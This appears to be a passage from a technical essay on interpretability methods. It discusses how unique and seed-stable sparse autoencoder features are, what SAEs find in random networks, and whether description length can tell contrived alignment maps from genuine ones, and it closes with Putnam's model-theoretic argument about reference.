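In the three-topic example, the directions add up to zero, so we can describe a sentence about chess as (1, 0, 0) or as (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and get the same activations. The values sum to 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, in which only chess is active. The penalty also makes feature values slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the total loss is lowest when the chess feature has a value of 0.9 instead of 1, because the smaller value reduces the penalty term by more than it increases the reconstruction error. A common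 alternative, the *TopK* SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values for each input.

Neither version uses information about what the model does with its activations afterwards. The researcher can therefore fix the dictionary before choosing the algorithm, which makes SAE features harder to tailor to a hypothesis than a rotation found by DAS. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, there are only 16,384 ways to match a variable to a single feature.

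But the objective can favour the wrong variables. Paulo and Belrose mention SAEs with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then not activate on "lion", because the "lion" feature can include the first-letter information, so that only one feature is active instead of two. A researcher who took the general feature to be the variable "starts with L" would then copy a zero from any source input with the word "lion", even though the word starts with L.

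SAE features also complicate interventions. An alignment map has to be invertible, but an SAE leaves some reconstruction error, which the researcher must keep separately and add back. Different settings of the features can also produce the same activations. Turning on chess, cooking and sailing together gives the same activations as turning all three off. The model therefore can't respond differently to these two interventions, whereas an algorithm can respond differently to any two settings of its variables.

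### When is a sparse description unique?

If only one dictionary could describe the activations sparsely, that would be a reason to take its features seriously. Mathematicians studied this problem long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove uniqueness under three conditions:

1. Every data point is an exact weighted sum of at most k directions from one dictionary.
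2. No two different sums of at most k directions give the same point. This is the *spark condition*, and it holds if any 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent.
3. There are enough data points, spread over the possible combinations of directions.

Any other dictionary of the same size that also describes the data exactly, with at most k active directions, must then be the same one up to reordering and rescaling. Neither change matters for a role claim, since reordering affects only a feature's label and rescaling only its units. They resemble the two changes that a ReLU permits, though Hillar and Sommer also allow a direction to change sign.

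The topics meet the spark condition for k = 1, because no two of the directions lie on the same line. They fail it for k = 2. The state (0.5, 0.87) is chess plus cooking, but it is also −1 times sailing. (Most SAEs exclude the second reading by not allowing negative values.)

It is hard to show that real activations meet these conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique features up to reordering and scaling, but trained SAEs have reconstruction error. Checking the spark condition is also computationally infeasible for large dictionaries. One of Hillar and Sommer's theorems assumes k + 1 random points from every possible set of k directions, and with 16,384 features and k = 64, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ such sets. The theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness with fewer points,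 though fewer may well be enough.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) relax these conditions. They prove that two SAEs will nearly agree, up to the order and sign of their features, if reconstruction error is low, the features used by any two inputs are close to perpendicular, and features occur in varied combinations. They also prove that SAEs with the same dictionary can still disagree, because for some dictionaries any encoder can be replaced with another that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

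Their experiments show how large the gap can be. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. After they matched features across runs, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). But on a given input, only 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both, or about 23 of each SAE's 40. Allowing negative feature values raised the overlap to 63%. A more powerful encoder reduced the reconstruction error but lowered the overlap to 38%, although the same encoder gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data made from random directions.

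Uniqueness also depends on what one assumes about the features. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat an SAE as a guess about the hidden variables that generated the activations, and point out that each type of SAE makes implicit assumptions about how those variables are distributed. If the hidden variables were independent and each followed the same normal distribution centered on zero, rotating them would leave their joint distribution unchanged, so no amount of activation data could reveal the original axes. Sparse variables don't have this symmetry, so sparsity can pick out particular directions, but activation data alone can't establish that the hidden variables are sparse.

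### Do different training runs find the same features?

The direct way to test uniqueness is to train several SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, or *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on a feedforward part of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30% of their features.

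Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This result is closer to Paulo and Belrose's than it looks, because Song and colleagues measure the average similarity of matched features, whereas Paulo and Belrose count the features that pass a threshold. An average of 0.80 is possible even if many features have no good match.

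In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to see which features fail to reappear. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on more text helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

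Unstable features were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

As a group, however, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the space they spanned were similar from seed to seed. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 of the features freely and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found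 the plane but divided it up differently from seed to seed. If the same thing happens in language models, a role claim about the whole subspace could hold for every seed even when a claim about one feature in it does not.

Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. The table gives some of their results for the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the SAE reconstructs, where 1 is perfect. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, below which the feature counts as inactive.

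| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The activations are the same in every row, so the differences come from the method. The most stable method does not necessarily find the truest features, since an objective can lead every run to the same wrong answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of them, while the other three types, including JumpReLU,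 recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK in GPT-2 but much worse at recovering known features in the artificial data. The two experiments used very different data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What SAEs find in random networks

If SAE features reflect what a network has learned, SAEs should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random values of about the same magnitude. As a control, they fed a trained model freshly sampled random noise in place of each token's embedding.

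To score a feature, one language model describes it from examples, and a language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks differed in how many different tokens a feature responds to, which is a simpler measure. This number rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It stayed low in the random models, where most features seemed to stand for one or a few tokens.

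These features are real in the sense that even a random network receives different numbers for different words and passes the differences on. But a good description of when a feature is active doesn't show that the network computes anything interesting with it.

Korznikov and colleagues did not change the language model but restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Random directions in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, are nearly perpendicular to each other, so these features could move little towards any "true" direction. They still scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. Across the restricted versions, the feature descriptions scored up to 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of how well single features predict known concepts, restricted SAEs scored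 0.69 and ordinary ones 0.72. The most important test for role claims edits features and checks whether the model's answers change as intended. Restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on it and ordinary ones 0.72, so even success under intervention did not show that training had found special directions.

Agreement between seeds does separate trained from random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The features could still get high description scores. This is the best evidence so far that stable features depend on something the model learned.

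### Where does the sparsity come from?

A TopK SAE with k = 64 activates at most 64 features for any activations, including pure noise, so the sparsity of an SAE's output is not evidence by itself. A more informative test is whether the SAE reconstructs the activations better than it would reconstruct comparable noise. Heap and colleagues made this comparison for artificial data and for GloVe, an older set of word vectors. At equal accuracy, SAEs needed much less activity to describe the artificial sparse data than to describe noise with the same mean and variance. The advantage was smaller for the word vectors.

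Some of the sparsity comes from the data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, so a feature for it will be inactive on almost every input. Multiplying by a weight matrix preserves this sparsity, because if x = Dz for a sparse list z, then Wx = (WD)z, with the same z and new directions. Heap and colleagues point out that the sparsity of the data depends on the subject. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) isn't necessarily rare, and earlier research found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

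Networks may also add sparsity themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed noise through a small random network with ReLUs, an SAE could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sparse. They do not know whether this effect or sparsity in the data contributes more in random transformers. Since sparse activations can arise without learning, a sparse description doesn't show that the network uses the features as variables.

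Training seems to determine which directions are stable, and the damage from removing stable features suggests that later layers use them. But that result is about large groups of features, so it doesn't establish the role of any particular one. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) turned individual features in Llama 3.1 up or down. The effects were sensitive to the layer, the size of the change and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

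A researcher can therefore use an SAE to propose candidates for a variable, preferably ones that reappear with other seeds. Showing that a candidate plays the variable's role still requires interchange interventions and the checks that expose parasite features. If no single feature passes, a group of features may, but the number of possible groups grows with group size. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples, so the claim that a variable needs "only a few features" becomes a weaker constraint with each added feature.

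## Can description length measure how contrived a map is?

Researchers can compare maps of every kind by the number of bits needed to specify them. Picking one feature from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and picking three takes about 39. They hope that a contrived map, which matches cases one at a time, will take far more bits than a map that follows a general rule.

### Counting the bits in a map

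The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly requires a program about as long as the list itself. *Romeo and Juliet* lies in between. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains that the play compresses well because many words recur, but that a very short program is extremely unlikely to print the exact text.

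No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (2022) describes this as perhaps the greatest obstacle to using it in practice. If such a procedure existed, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be a short description of the string, which contradicts the string's high complexity. Researchers therefore choose a code and count the bits an object takes in it, which gives an upper limit on the object's complexity.

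*Minimum description length* (MDL) is a related principle for choosing between models of some data. It prefers the model with the smallest total

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given the model),

where L is a length in bits. A model that memorises the data makes the first term large, and a model that is too simple makes the second term large.

The table below applies a simple code to four ways of locating a yes-or-no variable, with 16 bits for every real number.

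| Map | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 8 of 512 neurons | log₂ of 1.1 × 10¹⁷ possible choices | 57 |
| Specify one direction in 512 dimensions | 512 × 16 | 8,192 |
| List the variable's value for a million inputs | 1,000,000 × 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Specify a 256-dimensional subspace of 768 dimensions | 256 × 512 × 16 | 2,097,152 |

In the first three rows, the look-up table is far longer than the direction, as one would hope. The last row uses the size of the subspace that DAS found in BERT for "this word entails that word". An interchange intervention depends only on the subspace and not on the axes within it, so 256 × (768 − 256) numbers are enough to specify the subspace. Even so, the description of this linear map is twice as long as the look-up table. The table would become the longer of the two at about 2.1 million inputs, because it grows with every new input and the description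 of the subspace does not.

These figures also depend on the precision. If 4 bits per coordinate work as well as 16, the direction costs only 2,048 bits.

### A simplicity test for physical computation

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to choose between rival claims about what a physical system computes. An interpretation consists of two functions, one that maps physical states to states of an abstract machine and one that maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. Every true counterfactual about the machine's behavior on other inputs must have a counterpart that is true of the system. Among interpretations that meet this condition, the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity is the best.

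Requiring low complexity would not by itself exclude the clock and dial that Chalmers described. A map from clock readings to an automaton's states can run the automaton for the right number of steps, and a program that does this is short if the automaton is simple. But Millhouse judges the length of an interpretation relative to K(M), the complexity of the machine M. A map that runs the automaton by itself has to contain the automaton's rules, so it can't be much shorter than K(M). In a later paper, *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse admits having been vague about what K(M) is. The criterion also makes implementation a matter of degree, with no fixed point at which a system starts to implement a machine.

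This relative standard is hard to apply to neural networks because the proposed algorithms are so short. In Python, the three-step equality algorithm is `(a==b)==(c==d)`, which is 14 characters or 112 bits. Describing a single direction in 512 dimensions takes 73 times as many bits. Nearly every role claim, including true ones, would fail if judged against K(M). The criterion is more useful for ranking rival maps that connect the same network to the same algorithm.

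A different objection is that ordinary computers look like a counterexample to the claim that genuine implementation requires a simple map. Joslin pointed out in 2006 that one machine often implements another by running a program, and that common design features make the mapping complicated. With virtual memory, for instance, the operating system moves a program's data around in physical memory while the program keeps using the same addresses. A list of where every value was at every moment would be enormous, yet the computer clearly runs the program.

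Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity, and that such cases may even favour simplicity criteria over the alternatives. The complexity could be less than it seems because the computer has to find the data itself, so it keeps a table of current locations. A map can use the same table by following the rule "look up the current location, then read the value there", which stays short however often the data move.

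Similarly, the onion intervention on small recurrent networks needs only a direction for each of the 30 symbols and a scale for each position. For a state of 64 numbers, that comes to roughly 2,000 numbers, about as many as the 2,016 needed to specify a rotation of the same state. A limit on description length would therefore allow this non-linear map wherever it allows a full rotation.

### Short maps that do the work themselves

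The look-up table in the first comparison takes a million bits only if its entries follow no rule. If the table lists whether the first pair of objects matches, a one-line program can replace it. The relabelling of the small equality circuit was also short, since it added only one operation, same(D₁, D₂), but one cannot tell from its length that this operation is a step of the algorithm.

In an extreme example, *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) shows that a trivial Turing machine can "simulate" a universal one, which can run any program, if nothing limits the decoder that interprets the trivial machine's states. The trivial machine does little more than lengthen a row of 1s on its tape, while the decoder performs the universal machine's computation. The simulation is of no interest because the decoder is as complex as the universal machine.

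Even the map in the proof behind *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* can have a short description. Suppose activations have finite precision and the program for the map can read the network's weights. The program can identify an input from its activations by running the network on input 1, input 2 and so on until the activations match. To convert a mixture such as (7, 13, 13) back into activations, it computes the algorithm's answer for that mixture, then tries possible activations in order until it finds an unused setting that produces this answer. This program contains the algorithm and instructions for searching, but no list of cases. It would be extremely slow, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

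We therefore need to limit how much computation the map performs, as well as its length. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, note that researchers very often assume, almost always implicitly, that no non-trivial computation is hidden in the encoding or decoding map. They suggest enforcing this by bounding the time or memory the maps use. For example, the maps might have to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The bound also has a practical use, because a slow map would make it hard to set up the system or read out its result. If the computation being studied itself needs more than polynomial time, it may be reasonable to let the maps use as much power as it does, and for such cases Wolpert and Korbel propose a looser bound tied to that computation.

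A polynomial limit on the map's running time would rule out the slow search, but it would still allow same(D₁, D₂), which takes one step. Comparing objects, choosing between two names and adding two numbers all take polynomial time, so a map within the limit could carry out the whole algorithm. For claims about neural networks, the limit has to be tight enough that the map can't perform even one step of the proposed algorithm. Requiring the map to be linear comes closer, since the next layer's weights can absorb a linear map.

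The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes Anderson and Piccinini's (2024) rule that a physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. This rule doesn't depend on length or speed. The map in the proof breaks it because the map's coordinate for "the first pair matches" holds the number of the whole input. One can work out the final answer from this number, but not from the variable alone. The relabelled equality circuit passes because each value of its variables corresponds to a single value in the new description, which contains no extra information.

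### What the debate over probes settled

Researchers had already tried several of these ideas on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested how much a probe can learn by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

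Popular probes were not selective. Considering selectivity as well as accuracy also made it unclear which layer of ELMo, an early language model, represented parts of speech better. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) plots the best accuracy that probes reach at each level of complexity and scores the whole curve, rather than choosing a single level. On simple tasks such as labelling parts of speech, this method suggested that fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, encoded more grammar than BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that these tasks were too easy. When they used probes to predict the full grammatical structure of sentences, representations that take account of context did much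 better.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured both accuracy and effort in bits. They imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. One of their two methods is the online code.

1. Send the first block of labels without using a probe.
2. Let the sender and the receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
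3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label costs 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99.
4. Repeat until all the labels have been sent, and add up the bits.

With the first method, the description is short if the probe learns to predict the labels from few examples. The sender never transmits the probe's weights, so having more weights does not in itself lengthen the description. The second method includes the weights in the description and adjusts their precision during training. The two methods agreed in the experiments. Both separated real labels from random ones, and trained networks from untrained ones, more clearly than accuracy did.

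After this work, researchers could no longer rely on a probe's accuracy alone and had to judge it against a control or the effort needed to achieve it. But they did not agree on one measure of complexity, and even a very short code shows only that a probe can easily extract the information, not that the network uses it.

Both ideas can be applied to alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues in effect ran a control task when they trained maps to make a carry change a sum by, say, 7 instead of 10. An analogue of the online code would measure how many interventions a map must be trained on before it predicts the effects of new ones. This would penalise maps that have to learn each case separately, but maps that find a parasite feature might still learn quickly, because the features they connect are regular.

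### Compression in current interpretability methods

In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey treat a sparse autoencoder's list of active features and their strengths as a message, and apply MDL to that message. They point out that rewarding only accuracy and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries, which in the limit could have a separate feature for each input.

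Suppose there are a million inputs with 512 activations each. A dictionary that memorises every input as its own feature needs 20 bits per input to identify the active feature. A dictionary of 16,384 features with 10 active at a time needs 220 bits per input, if it takes 14 bits to identify each active feature and 8 bits to give its strength. But storing the memorising dictionary takes 8.2 billion bits, compared with 134 million for the smaller one. Leaving reconstruction errors aside, the totals for dictionary and inputs together are about 8.2 billion and 354 million bits. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that features for line segments gave better descriptions than either whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

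Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compress a network's weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Training favours splits in which the model needs only a few subcomponents to process each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why a short description per input is not enough. One could invent a separate component for every training input, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input and ignored on all others. Each input would then need just one component, but the components would form a giant look-up table and reveal nothing about how the model works. To rule this out, they require that the components an input doesn't need can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination without changing the output. The invented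 components fail this test because they interfere with each other when several are on.

Their own decomposition only partly passes. After about 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2. They don't aim for complete robustness, because a strict enough test would also exclude decompositions that seem valid.

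Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether they are minimising the right length. They want a short description of the computation that turns an input into an output, including its non-linear steps. A short list of the weights involved is only a stand-in for that, and they say the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The same doubt applies to alignment maps, because a map can have a short description and still make later steps more complicated to explain.

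*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) divides the description of a model into two parts. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to specify the components and the connections between them. *Interpretation complexity* is the length of the description needed to relate those components to human concepts, which depends on the interpreter. Rearranging a model improves the explanation only if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises. Their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so lowering it doesn't prove that the shortest explanation has become shorter.

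They illustrate representation complexity with a small linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. Each weight adds 8 bits, and each component or connection adds 16.

| Description | Components and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three matrices, with animal and colour mixed | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three matrices, with animal and colour separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

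The version with separate parts has the shortest description, as one would want. Gauderis and colleagues say that the specific numbers of bits assigned matter less than which description is shorter, but those numbers can change which one is shorter. If each component or connection takes 75 bits instead of 16, the single matrix takes 2,273 bits and the separated version 2,275, and the gap widens as that number rises. The separated version is still shorter than the mixed one whatever the number, because it uses fewer weights and fewer connections.

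### The length depends on the language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language too. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two languages A and B that can run every program,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where K_A(x) is the complexity of x in language A and c is the length of a program that lets A run programs written in B. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* states the main point, which is that this limit on the difference is the same for every x. For very long strings the constant becomes negligible, so mathematicians can often ignore it.

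Alignment maps are often not long enough for that. Take a layer with 512 neurons and a language A that names each neuron. A name takes 9 bits, since 2⁹ = 512. Specifying any other direction in A normally requires listing 512 coordinates. Language B is the same but names the 512 axes of some rotated coordinate system instead.

| | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 37 | 9 | 8,192 |
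| Rotated axis 37 | 8,192 | 9 |

Which direction counts as simple depends entirely on the language. To translate from B to A, a program has to contain the rotation, which takes 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits. The theorem therefore allows the lengths to differ by up to about 2.1 million bits, far more than the 8,183-bit difference at issue. If a short formula generates the rotation, this bound is much smaller, and a program in A can use the formula too. But a rotation that DAS has learned from data will usually have no such formula.

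Some comparisons give the same result in any reasonable language. A look-up table with random entries for a billion inputs takes about a billion bits to describe in A, and translating it into the other language can shorten that by at most 2.1 million bits. Its description is therefore longer than that of any single direction in both languages. So description length can show that memorising a huge number of unrelated cases is contrived, but not whether a neuron, a rotated direction or an SAE feature is the simplest place for a variable.

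A language can also include a short name for a contrived map. If B has a one-bit name for the look-up table, the table becomes the shortest map. We would reject such a language as contrived, but that requires a standard for judging languages. *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings* proposes restricting which reference computers to consider, and shows that one such restriction effectively removes the error term for simple strings. This makes the measure more useful if there is a reason to accept the restriction. David Lewis's ranking of properties by the length of their definitions has a similar problem, because it depends on the vocabulary in which the definitions are written.

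Gauderis and colleagues choose the code explicitly, and suggest giving short codes to structures that they expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If shorter codes always go to models that people understand better, then any rearrangement that shortens the representation also gives an explanation at least as good by their measure. This follows directly from the assumption about the code, so the question is whether anyone can find such a code. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) makes a related point about learning. Simplicity is a property of a description's form, whereas generalisation is a property of what the described thing does, so any link between them depends on interpretation. In theory they need not be linked, although in practice they are.

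The network may give us a reason to prefer one language. The ReLUs in a feedforward layer are a reason to prefer a language with short names for hidden units, but there is no such reason for the residual stream. In language A, a claim about the residual stream that takes 9 bits to state for one model would take 8,192 bits for a rotated copy that behaves the same.

### How many bits is accuracy worth?

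Even within one language, a longer map may be more accurate, so a researcher needs to know how many extra bits the added accuracy justifies. MDL seems to determine this number by using a single code to describe the map, the algorithm and the cases where the network disagrees with the algorithm.

Suppose a group of eight neurons has an IIA of 0.90 and a single direction has an IIA of 0.99. Listing the errors efficiently takes about 0.469 bits per intervention for the neurons (a 10% error rate) and about 0.081 bits for the direction (1%). Both maps use the same algorithm, so its length doesn't affect the comparison.

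| Number of interventions | Eight neurons: map + errors | One direction: map + errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57 + 4,690 = 4,747 | 8,192 + 808 = 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 57 + 46,900 = 46,957 | 8,192 + 8,079 = 16,271 |

MDL favors the neurons in the smaller test and the direction in the larger one, with the change at about 21,000 interventions. In most uses of MDL, a larger dataset is a good reason to accept a more complex model because it contains more evidence. But a researcher studying a network can run as many interventions as the computing budget allows, so how much complexity MDL accepts for a given gain in accuracy depends on when the researcher stops.

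With enough interventions, the length of any fixed map hardly matters. The code still penalises look-up tables, which grow with the number of cases, but it does not exclude a RevNet of fixed size. RevNets fitted the wrong algorithm to the networks trained on three pairs. The code is even less effective against parasite features. The maps that Sutter and colleagues used add only four numbers to a rotation, which take 64 bits if each is stored in 16, and they made the false carry variable look nearly perfect.

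The total code has two further problems. First, MDL compares models of the same data, but each alignment map defines its own interventions and so produces its own list of outcomes. In the example, the neurons and the direction are used to predict the results of different experiments. Second, the code favours empty explanations. An algorithm that gives the right answer in a single step has no intermediate variables, so it needs no map of the network's interior, and it makes no errors if the network solves the task. To rule this out, every explanation would have to account for the same facts about the network's interior, such as the results of a fixed set of interventions on its units.

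Gauderis and colleagues deal with the second problem by requiring an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers. They also set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than adding the errors to the length. They prefer this approach because the researcher has complete access to the network. But the user has to choose the maximum and how to measure error. The method Bushnaq and colleagues use to group their subcomponents has a similar setting, which balances the number of groups against their complexity. They say they did not tune it carefully.

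McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that such thresholds can't tell us what is real. The paper criticizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that a pattern in data is real if describing the pattern and recording the errors takes less space than listing the data bit by bit. McAllister imagines data that contain one pattern with a real cause and another without one. If we change the other causes at work, the noise changes, and the pattern without a cause may then give the shorter description, even though the real cause is still operating. Description length therefore depends partly on things unrelated to that cause. In a network, a different mix of inputs could similarly reverse the ranking of two maps.

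McAllister's conclusion that all patterns in data are equally real is less convincing. It rests on the claim that something in the world must cause every component of the data, but we can write a measurement of 5 as 100 − 95 even if nothing in the world produced the 100. Makelov and colleagues similarly objected that contributions that always cancel should not count as part of what a network does.

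Researchers can put off choosing an exchange rate between length and accuracy by reporting the shortest map they find at each level of accuracy, as *Pareto Probing* does for probes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest something similar for their subcomponents, with descriptions of a computation ranging from short and simplified to long and accurate. If one map is both shorter and more accurate than another on the same tests, it is better at any exchange rate, but this comparison holds only within the chosen description language.

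## How did Lewis answer Putnam's argument that reference is indeterminate?

Ranking properties by the length of their definitions requires a reason to prefer one vocabulary over others. David Lewis believed there is such a reason, because only a few properties mark objective similarities between things. He used this idea to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that if the world is independent of our theories about it, nothing makes the word "cat" refer to cats.

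### Changing every referent and no truth value

An *interpretation* of a language assigns an object to each name and a class of objects to each predicate. Suppose the world contains only Tom (a cat), Rex (a dog) and a cup, and both animals are asleep. On the ordinary interpretation, "cat" applies to Tom, and "sleeps" applies to Tom and Rex. We can build another interpretation by putting Rex wherever the ordinary one has Tom, the cup wherever it has Rex, and Tom wherever it has the cup.

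| | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "cat" | Tom | Rex |
| "sleeps" | Tom, Rex | Rex, the cup |
| "Tom is a cat" | true | true |
| "Every cat sleeps" | true | true |
| "Something that isn't a cat sleeps" | true (Rex) | true (the cup) |
| "Everything sleeps" | false (the cup doesn't) | false (Tom doesn't) |

Every word now stands for something else, but every sentence in the language keeps its truth value. An object belongs to a class exactly when its replacement belongs to the class of replacements, so simple sentences like "Tom is a cat" keep their truth values. So do sentences with relations such as "is bigger than", since we can replace both members of each pair. The words "and" and "not" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they combine, and "every" and "some" still cover the same three objects.

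A list of all the true sentences doesn't determine which interpretation is right. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam describes a permutation in which "cat" applies to dogs, "dog" applies to cats, and all other predicates change so that the same sentences stay true.

### Making a false theory true

A permutation leaves false sentences false. Putnam's main argument, the *model-theoretic argument*, shows how to make a false theory true. Take a theory with three sentences:

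- Tom is a cat.
- No cat sleeps.
- Everything that isn't a cat sleeps.

In the world of Tom, Rex and the cup, the second sentence is false because Tom is asleep, and the third is false because the cup isn't asleep. But the theory is consistent, so it has a *model*, meaning a collection of things it is true of. For example, it is true of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 if "Tom" names 1, "cat" applies to 1, and "sleeps" applies to 2 and 3. We can pair 1 with Tom, 2 with Rex and 3 with the cup, and reinterpret each word so that it refers to whatever is paired with its numbers. "Sleeps" then applies to Rex and the cup, and all three sentences are true of the original world.

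In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) applies this method to science as a whole. His target is *metaphysical realism*, the view that the world is so independent of how we represent it that even an ideal theory might be false. An ideal theory is consistent, predicts every observation correctly, and is as simple and plausible as anyone could want. Putnam assumes that the world has infinitely many parts and that the theory implies this. The theory then has, by a standard theorem of logic, a model with as many members as the world has parts. Pairing each member with a part gives an interpretation on which the ideal theory is true.

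The realist will object that this isn't the intended interpretation. Putnam asks what could make a different interpretation the intended one, when this one fits both the theory and the observations. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam adds the requirement that words for observable matters, such as "red" and "touches", apply correctly to everything people can observe. We can meet this requirement by taking a model and replacing the members that represent observable things with the things themselves. This fixes part of what "red" applies to but leaves open what "electron" refers to. If only sense experiences count as observed, it also leaves open what "cat" and "dog" refer to.

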